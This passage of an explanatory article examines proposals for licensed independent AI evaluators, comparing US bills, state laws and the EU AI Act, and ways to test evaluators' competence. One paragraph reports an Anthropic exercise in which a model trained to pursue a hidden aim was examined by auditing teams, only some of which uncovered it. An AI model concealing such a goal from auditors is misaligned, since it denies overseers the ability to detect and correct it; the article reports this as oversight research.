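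Two federal proposals would use licensed IVOs, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, CAISI would license IVOs to audit developers twice a year. The draft would also override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months.

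As of 4 December, none of the three main proposals Transformer was following had become law. All three, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

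The EU covers smaller models than Illinois does. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, but the Act lets it do so itself. Developers can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. According to MINT Research, AVERI notes that signatories must also give those evaluators adequate access, information and time.

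Under the Code, developers send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only when this helps manage the risks. The AI Office can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. CAISI and UK AISI have no such power and rely on developers' consent.

### How to test an evaluator

Laboratories that test blood, concrete or toys commonly hold accreditation, usually to an international standard such as ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors examine a laboratory's methods, equipment and records, watch its staff at work and return regularly. AI has a partial counterpart in ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. Those certificates cover how a company organises its AI work, not how often its product is wrong. There seems to be no accreditation scheme in general use for testing what models can do, or how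 often a product like discharge-summary software makes mistakes. Assessors would need an agreed testing method to check against, and AI testers don't yet share one.

A more direct way to test an evaluator is to give it cases whose answers the tester already knows. US medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents they don't know, typically five at a time, three times a year. For most tests they need at least 80% correct, and a laboratory that keeps falling short on a test can lose the right to perform it.

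An AI version could give evaluators several copies of a product, some with a planted fault. Suppose an evaluator catches only 60% of faults. If it gets five faulty copies and must catch at least four, it will pass about a third of the time by luck. If it gets 20 and must catch at least 16, it will pass only about 5% of the time. The set also needs sound copies, because otherwise an evaluator that called everything faulty would get a perfect score.

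Researchers at Anthropic ran an exercise like this in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This suggests that regulators should test evaluators with the access they will have in real work, since a team that finds a fault with full access may miss it with less. None of the state laws requires evaluators to pass a similar test.

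A second body can also repeat an evaluation, as the technical staff did in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes over findings to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. The idea comes from Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent expert review of a firm. Repeat tests of AI happen informally and mostly on models that anyone can use, as when Epoch reran Anthropic's science test.

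A second evaluator could in principle test a private model using the arrangement from AVERI's pilot with Google. MINT Research describes how the model and AVERI's encrypted questions went into a sealed area of Google's servers, where only code that both sides had approved could run. But AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, and it relied on Google's own services to verify the hardware. AVERI gave its results to Google privately, and the public got only a description of the method.

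Staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect finished company audits, reading the files to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's conclusion. In 2023 they found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, and these might have gone unnoticed without inspections. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately picks many riskier ones.

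AI has no routine equivalent, and an Illinois act may make one harder to create. To protect confidential material, the act lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and stop them from copying or keeping documents. An inspector checking the audit two years later might find little in the auditor's files. The state could fix this by requiring the developer to preserve everything the auditor saw, in a form an inspector could examine on site.

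An evaluator that fails any of these checks should risk losing its licence. California and Connecticut provide for this, but neither has licensed anyone yet. The Great American AI Act would weaken another deterrent by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might attract evaluators to a small field, but it would make losing the licence almost the only penalty for a careless evaluator.

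### How thorough was the audit?

Competent evaluators can do quick audits or deep ones. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI published with dozens of co-authors in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how deep an audit went.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. At levels 2 and 3, the auditor has progressively more access and checks more for itself. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

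The level describes how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is. A company could pass at level 1 and fail at level 3 because the deeper audit found a problem. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI would presumably rank near the bottom of the scale, and METR's open-ended work at Anthropic somewhat higher. The Illinois act doesn't mention levels, so audits could vary considerably in depth and still satisfy it.

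### Arguments over IVOs

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues for IVOs in a press release from Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. Government decides what outcomes it wants, licensed experts check whether companies achieve them, and companies take part because verification brings benefits. Legislators don't have to write detailed technical rules that soon go out of date, and the state doesn't have to employ enough experts to test every product. The state can also remove an evaluator that does poor work.

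Supporters can argue for IVOs without claiming they are enough by themselves. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents thought IVOs combined with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone.

Scholl argued in Transformer in July 2026 that audits can create false confidence while the methods are immature. A software trade group raised a related concern, that AI auditing is costly and still developing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025).

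An invented example shows how a weak audit can do harm. Suppose 10 of 100 products have a serious fault, and a hospital's own checks would catch half of them. If the hospital buys only products that pass its checks, about 5% of its purchases will be faulty. An evaluator that catches 3 of the 10 faulty products will approve 97 products, 7 of them faulty. If the hospital trusts this approval and drops its own checks, about 7% of its purchases will be faulty, which is worse than if the evaluator didn't exist. An evaluator that catches 9 of the 10 would cut the figure to about 1%.

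One reply is that evaluators will improve only with practice, and that without them companies check themselves. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit the false confidence by requiring each evaluation to come with a public statement of what it covered, the overall result and its limitations. This helps, but a buyer still can't tell whether the evaluator catches three faults in ten or nine in ten. States should therefore test evaluators on known cases before giving an evaluator's approval any legal weight. Connecticut will let companies use verification in court without requiring such tests.

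Kalkar and colleagues object that the laws focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect systems in everyday use. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If faulty discharge summaries seriously harmed one patient in each of 60 hospitals, the harm would count as 60 separate incidents and fall outside the definition. Kalkar and colleagues also criticise a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government act only against an imminent danger of similar scale.

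Defenders of this focus can reply that outsiders need the law's help most with unreleased models, because customers can't buy and test them. Lawsuits and lost sales are also least able to repair the harm done by disasters.

The objection also applies less to the voluntary measures. Connecticut's pilot covers injury, property damage, privacy and "other harms", and California could designate an evaluator that specialises in hospital software. But suppliers of ordinary products can decline to take part in the voluntary measures, and Illinois, the only state to require an audit, requires it only for catastrophic risk.

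A hospital's evaluator may also need information that only the model's developer has, such as when the model changed. Kalkar and colleagues want laws that require developers to share it with IVOs that test products built on their models. They cite the EU's AI Act, which already requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. The Illinois act does not give a hospital's evaluator a comparable right.
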